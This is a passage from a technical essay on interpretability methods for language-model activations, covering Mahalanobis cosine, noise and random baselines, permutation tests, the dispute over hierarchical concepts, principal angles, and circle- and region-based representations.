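The Mahalanobis cosine uses the covariance of the activations, Σ, measured on a particular set of texts:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

The numerator of this formula is the covariance between the readings along u and v, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes is therefore the correlation between their readings on those texts.

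Suppose the first dimension has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a Euclidean cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Their weights on the second dimension have opposite signs, but that dimension varies so little that their readings usually rise and fall together.

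The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation, so it also depends on the choice of texts. It will be higher between the falsehood and hostility probes in a collection where falsehood and hostility usually occur in the same texts than in one where they usually occur separately.

The causal inner product uses an inverse covariance and the Mahalanobis cosine does not, because they apply to different kinds of vector. A probe is a set of weights that multiplies an activation, so comparing two probes requires Σ. A difference in means is a difference between activations, so comparing two of them requires Σ⁻¹. In the example at the end of the previous section, two concepts had difference-in-means directions with a cosine of 0 and Fisher directions with a cosine of −0.98. With the within-class covariance as Σ, the Mahalanobis cosine of the Fisher directions is −0.80. Comparing the difference-in-means directions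 using Σ⁻¹ also gives −0.80, so the two methods no longer conflict. Using Σ for the difference-in-means directions would give +0.80.

### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one of them works on the other's data. They used the target dataset's covariance to compute the cosine between a probe trained on a source dataset and a reference probe trained on the target dataset. They then compared this cosine with how well the source probe did on target texts not used in the calculation.

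Their measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They used 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on gender and eight general language benchmarks, on subjects such as sentiment and topic. R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for, was at least 0.93 for the Mahalanobis cosine in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject. These are five of them:

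| Model and subject | R², Mahalanobis | R², Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The Euclidean cosine does badly because a probe can have large weights in dimensions where the target data hardly vary. Those weights change the angle but have almost no effect on the probe's readings. Correcting for this requires the full covariance matrix, which for the 70B model has 67 million entries. When Ying and colleagues dropped the off-diagonal entries and kept only the variance of each dimension, R² on the general benchmarks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

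They also prove why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let δ be the difference between the target's two group averages and S the within-class covariance, with equal numbers of texts in each group. For a probe w, let s be the distance between the averages along w, in standard deviations:

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀSw)

If the readings in each group are normally distributed, the AUROC depends only on s:

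AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Mahalanobis cosine with the reference probe also turns out to depend on w only through s. The covariance of all the target activations together is Σ = S + ¼δδᵀ, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread within them. The best possible reference probe is the Fisher direction S⁻¹δ, for which s takes its largest value, z. Putting both into the formula for the cosine gives

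cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²).

Both the AUROC and the cosine are S-shaped functions of s, and they level off at nearly the same rate. Plotting the AUROC against the cosine therefore gives almost a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.56, near s = 0. A probe with s = 1 has a cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe with s = 2 has a cosine of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.92. The line flattens only as the cosine approaches 1.

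The proof depends on four conditions, and Ying and colleagues checked what happens when each fails. If the cosine uses the within-class covariance S instead of Σ, it equals s/z exactly and never levels off, so the line becomes a curve and R² on the main truthfulness data drops from 0.98 to 0.83. If the reference probe is a difference in means that is not close to the Fisher direction, R² drops to 0.79.

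They tested the other two conditions on synthetic data. When the groups overlap heavily, so that z is 2 or less, each dataset has its own slope, and a single line through all of them gives an R² of 0.67. When one group is much rarer than the other, down to 0.4% of the texts, the slope steepens and R² is 0.84. In the real data, z was above 20 for every dataset. These values are probably inflated, since they measured z on the same texts they used to estimate the covariance, and many datasets had fewer texts than activation dimensions.

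Forecasting with this method requires labelled texts from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can simply run the source probe on them. The result is more useful for interpreting the cosine. A Mahalanobis cosine of 0.45 with a good reference probe corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 on balanced data, while a Euclidean cosine of 0.45 doesn't correspond to any particular AUROC. However, a large share of the researchers who compare directions use difference-in-means directions, and they cannot rely on this correspondence.

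### Storage and readout directions

So far, each comparison has been between vectors of the same kind. But the direction along which a model stores a concept can differ from the one along which a probe reads it, like the patterns and filters of Pahde and colleagues. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

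where zᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and aᵢ is its storage direction. A linear probe reads the concept as bᵢ·x, where bᵢ is the readout direction. For accurate readings, bᵢ·aᵢ must be close to 1, and bᵢ·aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other concept j. Nothing here requires two storage directions to be perpendicular to each other.

In two dimensions, let the storage directions for "cat" and "happy" be (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. The readout directions (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover the strength of each concept without interference from the other. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the activation (5, 3), which gives readings of 5 − 3 = 2 for "cat" and 3 for "happy". The two readout directions have a cosine of −0.71, so whether the concepts look similar or opposed depends on which pair of vectors one compares.

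Garg and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be almost total, even for a very large number of concepts. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors: one vector cᵢ for each concept and two extra ones, p and q. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + kp and bᵢ = cᵢ + kq

Because p and q are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, they add almost nothing to the product bᵢ·aⱼ. The product stays close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise, so the readings remain accurate. But with k = 3, any two storage directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout directions, while each concept's storage and readout directions have a cosine of only about 0.1.

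This works only because the vectors are long, about 3.2 each in the example. Garg and colleagues' second proposition shows that if no storage or readout vector is longer than L, and readings are off by at most ε, the cosine between a concept's storage and readout directions is at least (1 − ε)/L². As L approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the two directions must coincide, and the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular. But even with perfect readings, an L of 1.1 guarantees a cosine of only 0.83 between a concept's storage and readout directions, and the bound permits a cosine of up to 0.56 between the storage directions of two different concepts. The propositions are purely mathematical and do not establish how long these vectors are in trained models.

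Steering vectors based on a difference in means are closer to storage directions, and probe weights are readout directions. Code stores both as lists of d numbers, so a researcher can compute the cosine between them. Yao and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates multiplies a steering vector by a matrix A but multiplies a probe by the inverse transpose of A. The cosine between them is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen way of measuring angles. With k = 3 in the construction above, a steering vector and a probe for the same concept would have a Euclidean cosine of about 0.1.

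## Judging whether a cosine is large or small

To interpret a cosine between two concept directions, we need to know roughly what it would be if the concepts were unrelated and what it would be if they were the same. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical cosine between two random directions. Noisy estimates of two almost identical directions can have a cosine of 0.68, so that value doesn't necessarily mean the concepts only partly overlap.

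### Random directions

Take two random, independent vectors of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. Rotate the space so that the first becomes (1, 0, 0, …, 0), which leaves the angle unchanged. The cosine is now the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages 0, since positive and negative values are equally likely, and its standard deviation is

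1/√d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096 and 0.011 when d is 8,192. In Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, only about one in 700 pairs of random directions would have a cosine at least 0.05 from zero.

Real activations do not fit this baseline because they are anisotropic, meaning they do not spread evenly in all directions. This is partly because they share a large common component. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, point out that two activations picked at random from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. The size of the effect depends on the model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared random pairs of comments using three text encoders and found average cosines of 0.92, 0.52 and 0.11.

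Subtracting one group average from another removes the common component, but what remains still varies mostly along a few dimensions, and this also raises the cosines. Suppose we draw two random vectors whose variances along the axes of the space are λ₁ to λ_d. Their product has a mean square of Σλᵢ², and each has a mean squared length of Σλᵢ, so the typical size of the cosine is about

√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

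If the variance is the same along all d axes, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors is 1/√d. But if ten of 4,096 axes hold half the variance and the others share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 0.16, as if the space had only 40 dimensions, and a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

A baseline computed from the model's own activations is therefore better. One can split a collection of texts at random into two groups and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Repeating this gives many meaningless directions, and the cosines between them serve as the baseline. Cosines between directions for many unrelated concepts make a stricter baseline, because real contrast sets can share differences that random groups lack.

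### Noise in the estimates

The split-half cosine is the cosine between directions computed from two random halves of one contrast set. It is a benchmark for the value to expect when two directions are the same.

Noise lowers cosines because it makes vectors longer without making them more alike. Write an estimated direction as u + e, where u is the true vector and e is the error. In a space with many dimensions, e is usually close to perpendicular to u and to the error in any other estimate. The product of two independent estimates of the same direction is then about |u|², while each has a squared length of about |u|² + |e|². The cosine between them is the estimate's reliability:

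r = |u|² / (|u|² + |e|²)

For two different concepts, the errors likewise drop out of the product but stay in the lengths, which gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

The reliabilities in this formula are for estimates from all the data. A split-half cosine h is lower, because averaging half as many texts doubles the squared error. The reliability for all the data is therefore r = 2h/(1 + h).

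Suppose the true cosine between two directions is 0.9 and each has a split-half cosine of 0.6. Each direction's full-data reliability is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so the observed cosine will be about 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68. A researcher would measure an angle of 48 degrees instead of the true 26, and could easily conclude that the model partly separates the two concepts. Dividing the observed cosine by 0.75 recovers the true value of 0.9.

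By the same reasoning, r/(1 − r) should grow in proportion to the number of texts. The story-based directions of Scherbakov and colleagues fit this well. From their cosines with 8 stories on each side, the formula predicts exactly the range they found with 128 stories, and about 0.98 with 500, slightly below what they measured.

If the split-half cosine is 0.1, the correction multiplies the observed cosine and any error in it by 5.5, so the result can exceed 1. The correction is also valid only if the two concepts' errors are independent, which they are not if their contrast sets share texts. It removes only sampling noise. Both halves of a contrast set have the same prompt format, so a direction that mostly reflects the format can still have a high split-half cosine.

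*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows why the check is needed. It studied how MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions, represents the distance to the object it is reaching for. One linear probe learned to predict distances under 15 cm, with every larger distance counted as 15 cm. Another learned to predict distances from 15 to 70 cm, with every smaller distance counted as 15 cm.

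The cosine of 0.04 between the two probes makes them look closer to perpendicular than they probably are. Two copies of the same probe, fitted on different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.23, so even identical directions would have looked far apart. The correction raises 0.04 to about 0.11, or to 0.17 if the 0.04 also came from half the data. These figures are rough, since the formula is for averages and not for trained probes, but they are still far from 1.

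The researchers also built synthetic activations that held distance along a single direction. The same two probes, fitted to this data, had a cosine of 0.95, so the fitting procedure doesn't make probes perpendicular by itself. Since 0.95 is far above 0.23, the synthetic data must have been much less noisy than the real data, and this control can't replace the split-half comparison. Erasing 32 directions for far distances from the activations destroyed the far readings but left the near ones largely intact, which is better evidence and doesn't depend on cosines.

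### Shared baselines

The earlier equilateral triangle, in which a shared baseline gave lying and flattery a cosine of 0.5, is close to what we should expect for any two unrelated concepts. Let a and b be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and c the average for the neutral texts, all measured from the centre of the activations. If the three are independent, they will be nearly perpendicular. Suppose they also have the same length, s. The product of the two concept directions is

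(a − c)·(b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + c·c ≈ s²

because only the last term is not close to zero. Each direction has a squared length of about 2s², so the cosine is s²/2s² = 0.5. That is 32 times the random baseline for 4,096 dimensions, for two concepts that have nothing to do with each other.

If the baseline is instead the average of n unrelated groups, its squared length falls to s²/n, and the expected cosine becomes 1/(n + 1). The 100-noun baseline in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* should therefore add only about 0.01 to the cosine.

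Drawing a fresh sample of neutral texts for each concept does not solve the problem. The sampling errors become independent, but both samples have the same underlying average, so both directions still contain the difference between neutral texts and the rest. A better baseline is a separate counterpart for each concept, such as honest answers for lying and blunt feedback for flattery. When only a shared baseline is available, one can measure several unrelated concepts against it and use their cosines as the floor.

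### Text length

Some researchers average the activations of all the tokens in a text instead of keeping one. The cosine between two such averages then depends on how long the texts are. Mitra and Kumar model each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ as it is and divides the size of the noise by √n, so longer texts end up closer to μ and to one another. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is

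1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/|μ|²

This is the noise formula with a true cosine of 1. Mitra and Kumar checked it on random vectors with d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ about 41. The expected cosine is then 0.20 between two 10-token texts, 0.71 between two 100-token texts and 0.96 between two 1,000-token texts, even though none of the texts has any content.

The study also used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had found that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. In four models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths accounted for 52 to 75% of the variation in how close the Python solutions were to those in the other languages. In another model, length accounted for 23% of the variation in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German sentences.

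The formula is only approximate for real text, because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the effect remains. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length* cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, so that only length changed. With one encoder, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 to 0.61. Subtracting the overall average did not remove the effect of length. In another encoder, the similarity after subtraction was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150, because very short comments lay in one region and very long comments in another.

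If the texts with the concept in a contrast set are longer than those without it, the difference in means includes a component for length. Two concept directions with this flaw will share that component. Using texts of matched length avoids the problem.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the data to estimate what cosines would arise by chance. Suppose we want to know whether the directions for lying and for false statements differ by more than noise. We pool the contrast pairs for both concepts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, compute a direction from each group and take the cosine. We do this 999 times and count how many of the shuffled cosines are at least as low as the real one. If none is, the p-value is 1/1,000, because the real arrangement counts as one of the thousand.

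The labels to shuffle have to be chosen to fit the question. Swapping the labels "with the concept" and "without the concept" tests whether a contrast set contains any direction at all, not whether two concepts share one. With enough texts, even a true cosine of 0.99 will be significantly different from 1, so the noise-corrected cosine should be reported alongside the p-value.

With hundreds of contrast pairs, there are so many possible arrangements that only the number of shuffles we run limits how small the p-value can be. But to test a claim about groups of concepts, we have to shuffle the concepts, and there may be very few of them. Suppose the claim is that three kinds of deception resemble one another more than they resemble three emotions. There are 20 ways to choose three concepts out of six, but swapping the two groups gives the same comparison, which leaves 10 arrangements. The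 smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.1, however clear the pattern is. With four concepts in each group, there are 35 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

More texts or more shuffles cannot lower that limit. Counting every cosine as a separate observation cannot lower it either. Eight concepts give 28 cosines, but each direction appears in seven of them, so one unusual direction can shift a quarter of the cosines.

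### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

The choice of what to shuffle is central to a dispute about how models represent nested categories, such as animal, mammal and dog. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the token vectors of Gemma-2B (vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, d = 2,048) and measured angles with the causal inner product.

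In their theory, adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, so the vector should be perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "mammal". They choose each vector's length so that its inner product with every word in the category equals its inner product with itself. It follows that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile should form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions).

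To test this, they took 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words, and estimated a vector for each with a variant of the Fisher direction. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. With the Euclidean cosine, the two were no longer nearly perpendicular. Steering with the plant-to-animal vector also worked as predicted. Adding it raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06.

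In their critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and three colleagues reran the paper's code on meaningless categories. They used five lists of about a hundred random words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These lists also produced right angles and simplices, as did the animal categories when they replaced Gemma's token vectors with random numbers.

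The existence of a simplex is not evidence about meaning. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane.

For the right angles, the critics give an example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening, the step that puts the causal inner product into practice, makes the six token vectors perpendicular. Now invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" containing only a. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

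blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 1/3

so blegg·(lant − blegg) = 0. The parent is perpendicular to the step from parent to child, although both categories are nonsense. (The critique adds up the tokens instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the averages fit Park and colleagues' definition.) Whitening cannot make 256,000 vectors perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. The critics argue that it comes close enough for the result to hold approximately, with errors of about 1/√d, or 0.02.

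Park and colleagues responded by adding baselines to a revised version. When they replaced each category's parent with a random category in one baseline, the cosine was no longer near 0. This rules out the simplest objection, that everything is perpendicular in a large space. If a child z and a parent p are unrelated, then (z − p)·p is about −|p|², and the cosine between z − p and p is about −0.71 when z and p have equal length.

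In another baseline, they shuffled the token vectors among the words, which made every category a random list but kept the mammal list inside the animal list. The right angles remained, and they showed that the shared words alone are enough to produce them, as in the "blegg" example. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine stayed close to 0 with the real token vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. Kiho Park concluded in a reply to the critics that the right angles do not come merely from overlapping lists or high dimensions.

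However, sampling noise alone would produce that −0.2. Any error in the parent's estimate also appears, with its sign reversed, in the step from parent to child. For averages of random vectors, this gives a cosine between −0.24 and −0.19 when the parent has two to three times as many words as the child. Words in a real category share a lot, so their average is much less noisy and the effect is smaller. The baseline therefore shows that real categories have reliable vectors and random lists do not. Another of the paper's tests supports this. Words left out of the estimate scored close to 1 on their category's vector, but close to 0 after shuffling.

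None of these baselines tests a meaningless grouping of meaningful categories. Suppose we put dogs, furniture and currencies under one invented parent. If their three vectors are about equally long and nearly perpendicular, the "blegg" arithmetic applies to them as it did to a, b and c. The parent would be perpendicular to each step from parent to child, and using 70% of the words would not change this, because each category's vector is reliable. Right angles alone therefore cannot show that the model represents the hierarchy. Similarity between siblings is better evidence. Mammal and bird have a clearly positive cosine, as the theory predicts if both contain an "animal" component, and similarities between siblings disappear after shuffling.

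The two sides also disagree about opposites. The critics expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, but found them scattered around zero. Park replied that this plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the random baseline for 2,048 dimensions. A shared component is plausible because joy and sadness are both emotions, and some texts make both words more likely. However, the positive cosine means that steering away from sadness would not by itself steer towards joy.

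A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), accepts that the hierarchy is there but attributes it to which words appear together. Nava and Wyart observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, under simple assumptions, word vectors built from these co-occurrence statistics separate broad categories along their main axes and finer ones along later axes. For example, one axis splits animals from plants, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method for making word vectors, and in Gemma-2B's token vectors. On their account, the right angles are approximate and need no mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

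It is also unclear whether any of this applies to earlier layers, since Park and colleagues' whitening works only for the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) has begun to study hierarchies in those earlier layers, including members whose names take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth among baseball players. Sycophancy and truthfulness are even harder to study because, as the critics point out, it is not clear which pairs of single words would define them.

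## When a concept needs more than one direction

A single direction captures only part of some concepts. For example, a model may represent the months of the year around a circle, or emotions across many separate regions of activation space. Researchers can describe such concepts with subspaces, curves or regions instead, but these usually take more data to estimate, and one cosine is not enough to compare them.

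### Principal angles

A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of a few directions. For example, two non-parallel directions span a plane. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, so the cosines between the directions chosen for one plane and those chosen for another do not show how the two planes are oriented relative to each other.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. To compute them, we build a matrix A whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the first subspace, and a matrix B in the same way for the second. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular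 values of AᵀB, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes.

Suppose one plane in three dimensions is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A second plane shares the line along (1, 0, 0) but is tilted by 60 degrees, so (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87) span it. Then

AᵀB = [1, 0; 0, 0.5]

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. We could also describe the second plane by (0.71, 0.35, 0.61) and (0.71, −0.35, −0.61). The entries of AᵀB would then be 0.71, 0.71, 0.35 and −0.35, but its singular values would still be 1 and 0.5.

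The angle of 0 is no sign of a special relationship, because any two planes through zero in three dimensions share a line. Larger spaces also produce some alignment by chance. For random subspaces, each entry of AᵀB has a mean square of 1/d, and the squares of the singular values add up to the squares of the entries. Two random k-dimensional subspaces therefore have principal angles with a typical cosine of

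√(k/d)

With k = 16 and d = 4,096, this is 0.06, four times the figure for single directions. The largest of the 16 cosines will be about 0.12.

Ignoring the angles expected between random subspaces can reverse a conclusion. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a model. One group of sparse autoencoders was trained on what the adapters added to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and another on the original model's activations. The principal angles between the two groups' 256-dimensional subspaces averaged 74 degrees, which the paper treats as strong evidence of separation. But random subspaces of that size in a 3,584-dimensional space would average about 77 degrees. The two groups' subspaces were therefore slightly more aligned than random ones, and the angles give no evidence that the adapter uses a separate part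 of the space.

The same paper uses linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which measures whether two sets of activations for the same texts have the same pattern of similarities between texts:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y is one text's activation, with the average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either set of activations leaves CKA unchanged. If a model arranged the months in identical circles in two perpendicular planes, the CKA between the circles would be 1, even though every principal angle between the planes would be 90 degrees. CKA therefore measures how similarly two layers or two models organise the same texts, but not whether two concepts occupy the same part of the space.

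### Circles and other curves

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. *The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists several later papers with the same finding, as well as smooth curves for years in history and for the position of a character in a line of text.

To see what a single direction would miss, suppose the months lie on a circle, with January at (1, 0) and each month 30 degrees after the last. April is then at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The first coordinate separates January from July but is 0 for both April and October. The difference in means between month words and other words can show that a word is a month but not which one, because the twelve positions average to (0, 0).

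Describing the circle takes a plane, which needs twice as many numbers as a single direction. The larger burden is collecting data that covers the whole circle. A contrast set with only January and July would yield a single line, and the result would not show that anything was missing.

Finding a circle does not show that the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to work out what month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B does not move six steps round the circle but adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February.

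Feucht and colleagues located the parts of this calculation with distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace by its effect on the model's answers. Suppose one prompt asks for two months after April and another for six months after October. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying only that part of the activation from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts the subspace until such swaps work as often as possible. Using 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task, they found subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions, which take about 33,000 to 66,000 numbers each to store. The best subspace was usually the largest they tried, so these sizes do not show how many dimensions the concepts need.

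They trained separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, then measured the overlap between tasks by averaging the cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces. As a baseline they used 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, for which the average should be about 0.05. The overlap between the subspaces for the answers rose far above the baseline around layers 16 to 20. The subspaces for the starting value and for the number to be added also overlapped more than chance just before the model combined the two values at layer 18.

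This baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, because Feucht and colleagues initialized each subspace inside the high-variance part of the activations. Random subspaces drawn from that part would be a fairer comparison.

Swapping activations between tasks gave stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At the best layer, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a months question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

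The activations at layer 18 contained circles that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. At the final token, a circle for the answer's month could be found reliably only from layers 22 to 25. The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the answer wrapped round into the next year. On a circle of months, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

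Curves also matter for steering. Adding a multiple of a direction moves an activation in a straight line, and a straight line from January to July passes through the centre of the circle, where there is no month. Sarfati and colleagues (2026) raised the same concern about a model's beliefs, the probabilities it infers from the text so far. In their work, which *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces, these beliefs lie on curved surfaces, or manifolds, and steering follows the surface.

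A single direction fitted to such a surface would not capture how the correct step changes from place to place. The simplest way to record a curve is to store the average activation at many points along it. Twenty points, each averaged over 100 texts, would require 2,000 texts and, in a 4,096-dimensional space, about 82,000 stored numbers. A surface that tracks two quantities at once would need a grid of such points, so the number of texts and stored numbers grows quickly with each added quantity.

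### Regions

A direction has no location or width. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) adds both by fitting a region called a capsule to the activations of a concept's examples. The capsule's axis is the average direction of those activations, each first scaled to length 1. Three more numbers set its boundary: the largest distance from the axis, measured as 1 minus the cosine, and the smallest and largest activation lengths. A capsule takes d + 3 numbers, three more than a direction, and Tang and colleagues fitted each one to 50 examples.

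On average, the capsules contained 94.3% of new examples of their concepts, but we can learn almost nothing about the concepts from this figure because any group of examples would give a similar one. If 50 examples set a boundary at their most extreme value, a new example from the same group has about a 1 in 51 chance of falling beyond it, so about 94% of new examples should fall inside three such boundaries. A region bounded only by the two lengths should contain about 96%, and Tang and colleagues measured 96.2%.

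The more informative test is how well capsules exclude non-examples. When equal numbers of examples and non-examples are tested, a score of 0.5 means that a capsule contains as many non-examples as examples. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words but only 0.57 for meanings labelled by people. At 0.57, a capsule contains about three non-examples for every four examples. For concepts in images, the averages were between 0.50 and 0.55.

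One likely reason is that the capsule's axis comes from the concept's examples alone, so it still includes the large component that all activations share.

Capsules may be more useful for tracking a concept's spread, which a direction does not measure. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems and followed the concept of a minute as a unit of time. In the last layer, the angle between the axis and the furthest example fell from about 73 to 66 degrees. The axis hardly moved, so comparing directions before and after training would have shown almost no change. However, a single unusual example can set that angle, so the full distribution of angles is more reliable evidence. For the concept "stripes" in an image model, this distribution showed two clusters that a single axis had merged.

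Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the whole activation space into regions without choosing any concepts in advance. They model an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre. The columns of the matrix Wₖ are directions in which activations within the region vary, and z gives the position along each one. Training adjusts the centres and directions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. An activation near a border can belong partly to several regions.

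In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered broad topics. In a region for films, the local directions separated genres. A direction estimated from all texts would miss this structure, because the difference between two film genres may be irrelevant to a text about chemistry. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings, so a concept such as emotion covered several of them.

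The description is expensive. The largest mixtures have 32,000 regions with 10 local directions each, and Shafran and colleagues trained every mixture on 100 million activations. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the centres and directions come to

32,000 × 11 × 4,096 ≈ 1.4 billion numbers

which is more than a sixth as many as the model has weights.

The benefit was clearest in steering. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually worked better than adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder, and typically scored about twice as high. Shafran and colleagues also tested how well the regions located concepts that affect the model's answers. The mixtures did better than sparse autoencoders and were often close to distributed alignment search, which, unlike the mixtures, learns from labelled examples.

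Comparing two regions requires both their subspaces and their centres. The individual columns of Wₖ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them within their subspace gives an equally good model, so principal angles are the right way to compare the subspaces. But principal angles don't measure location, so two parallel planes have principal angles of 0 even if they are far apart and no activation could belong to both.

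### Neurons or directions

All these descriptions assume that researchers have to search activation space for the right units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the model's own neurons are already good units. Neurons belong to the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a number from the activation's components along directions fixed by its weights, then multiplies another fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

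Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity, and they usually explained it by superposition. One famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the example well known, now thinks the evidence was misread. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron detects a V shape that both share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

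Cammarata instead proposes that neurons start with one pattern and branch out to related ones during training. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay, as quoted by the blog thezvi, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, have one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

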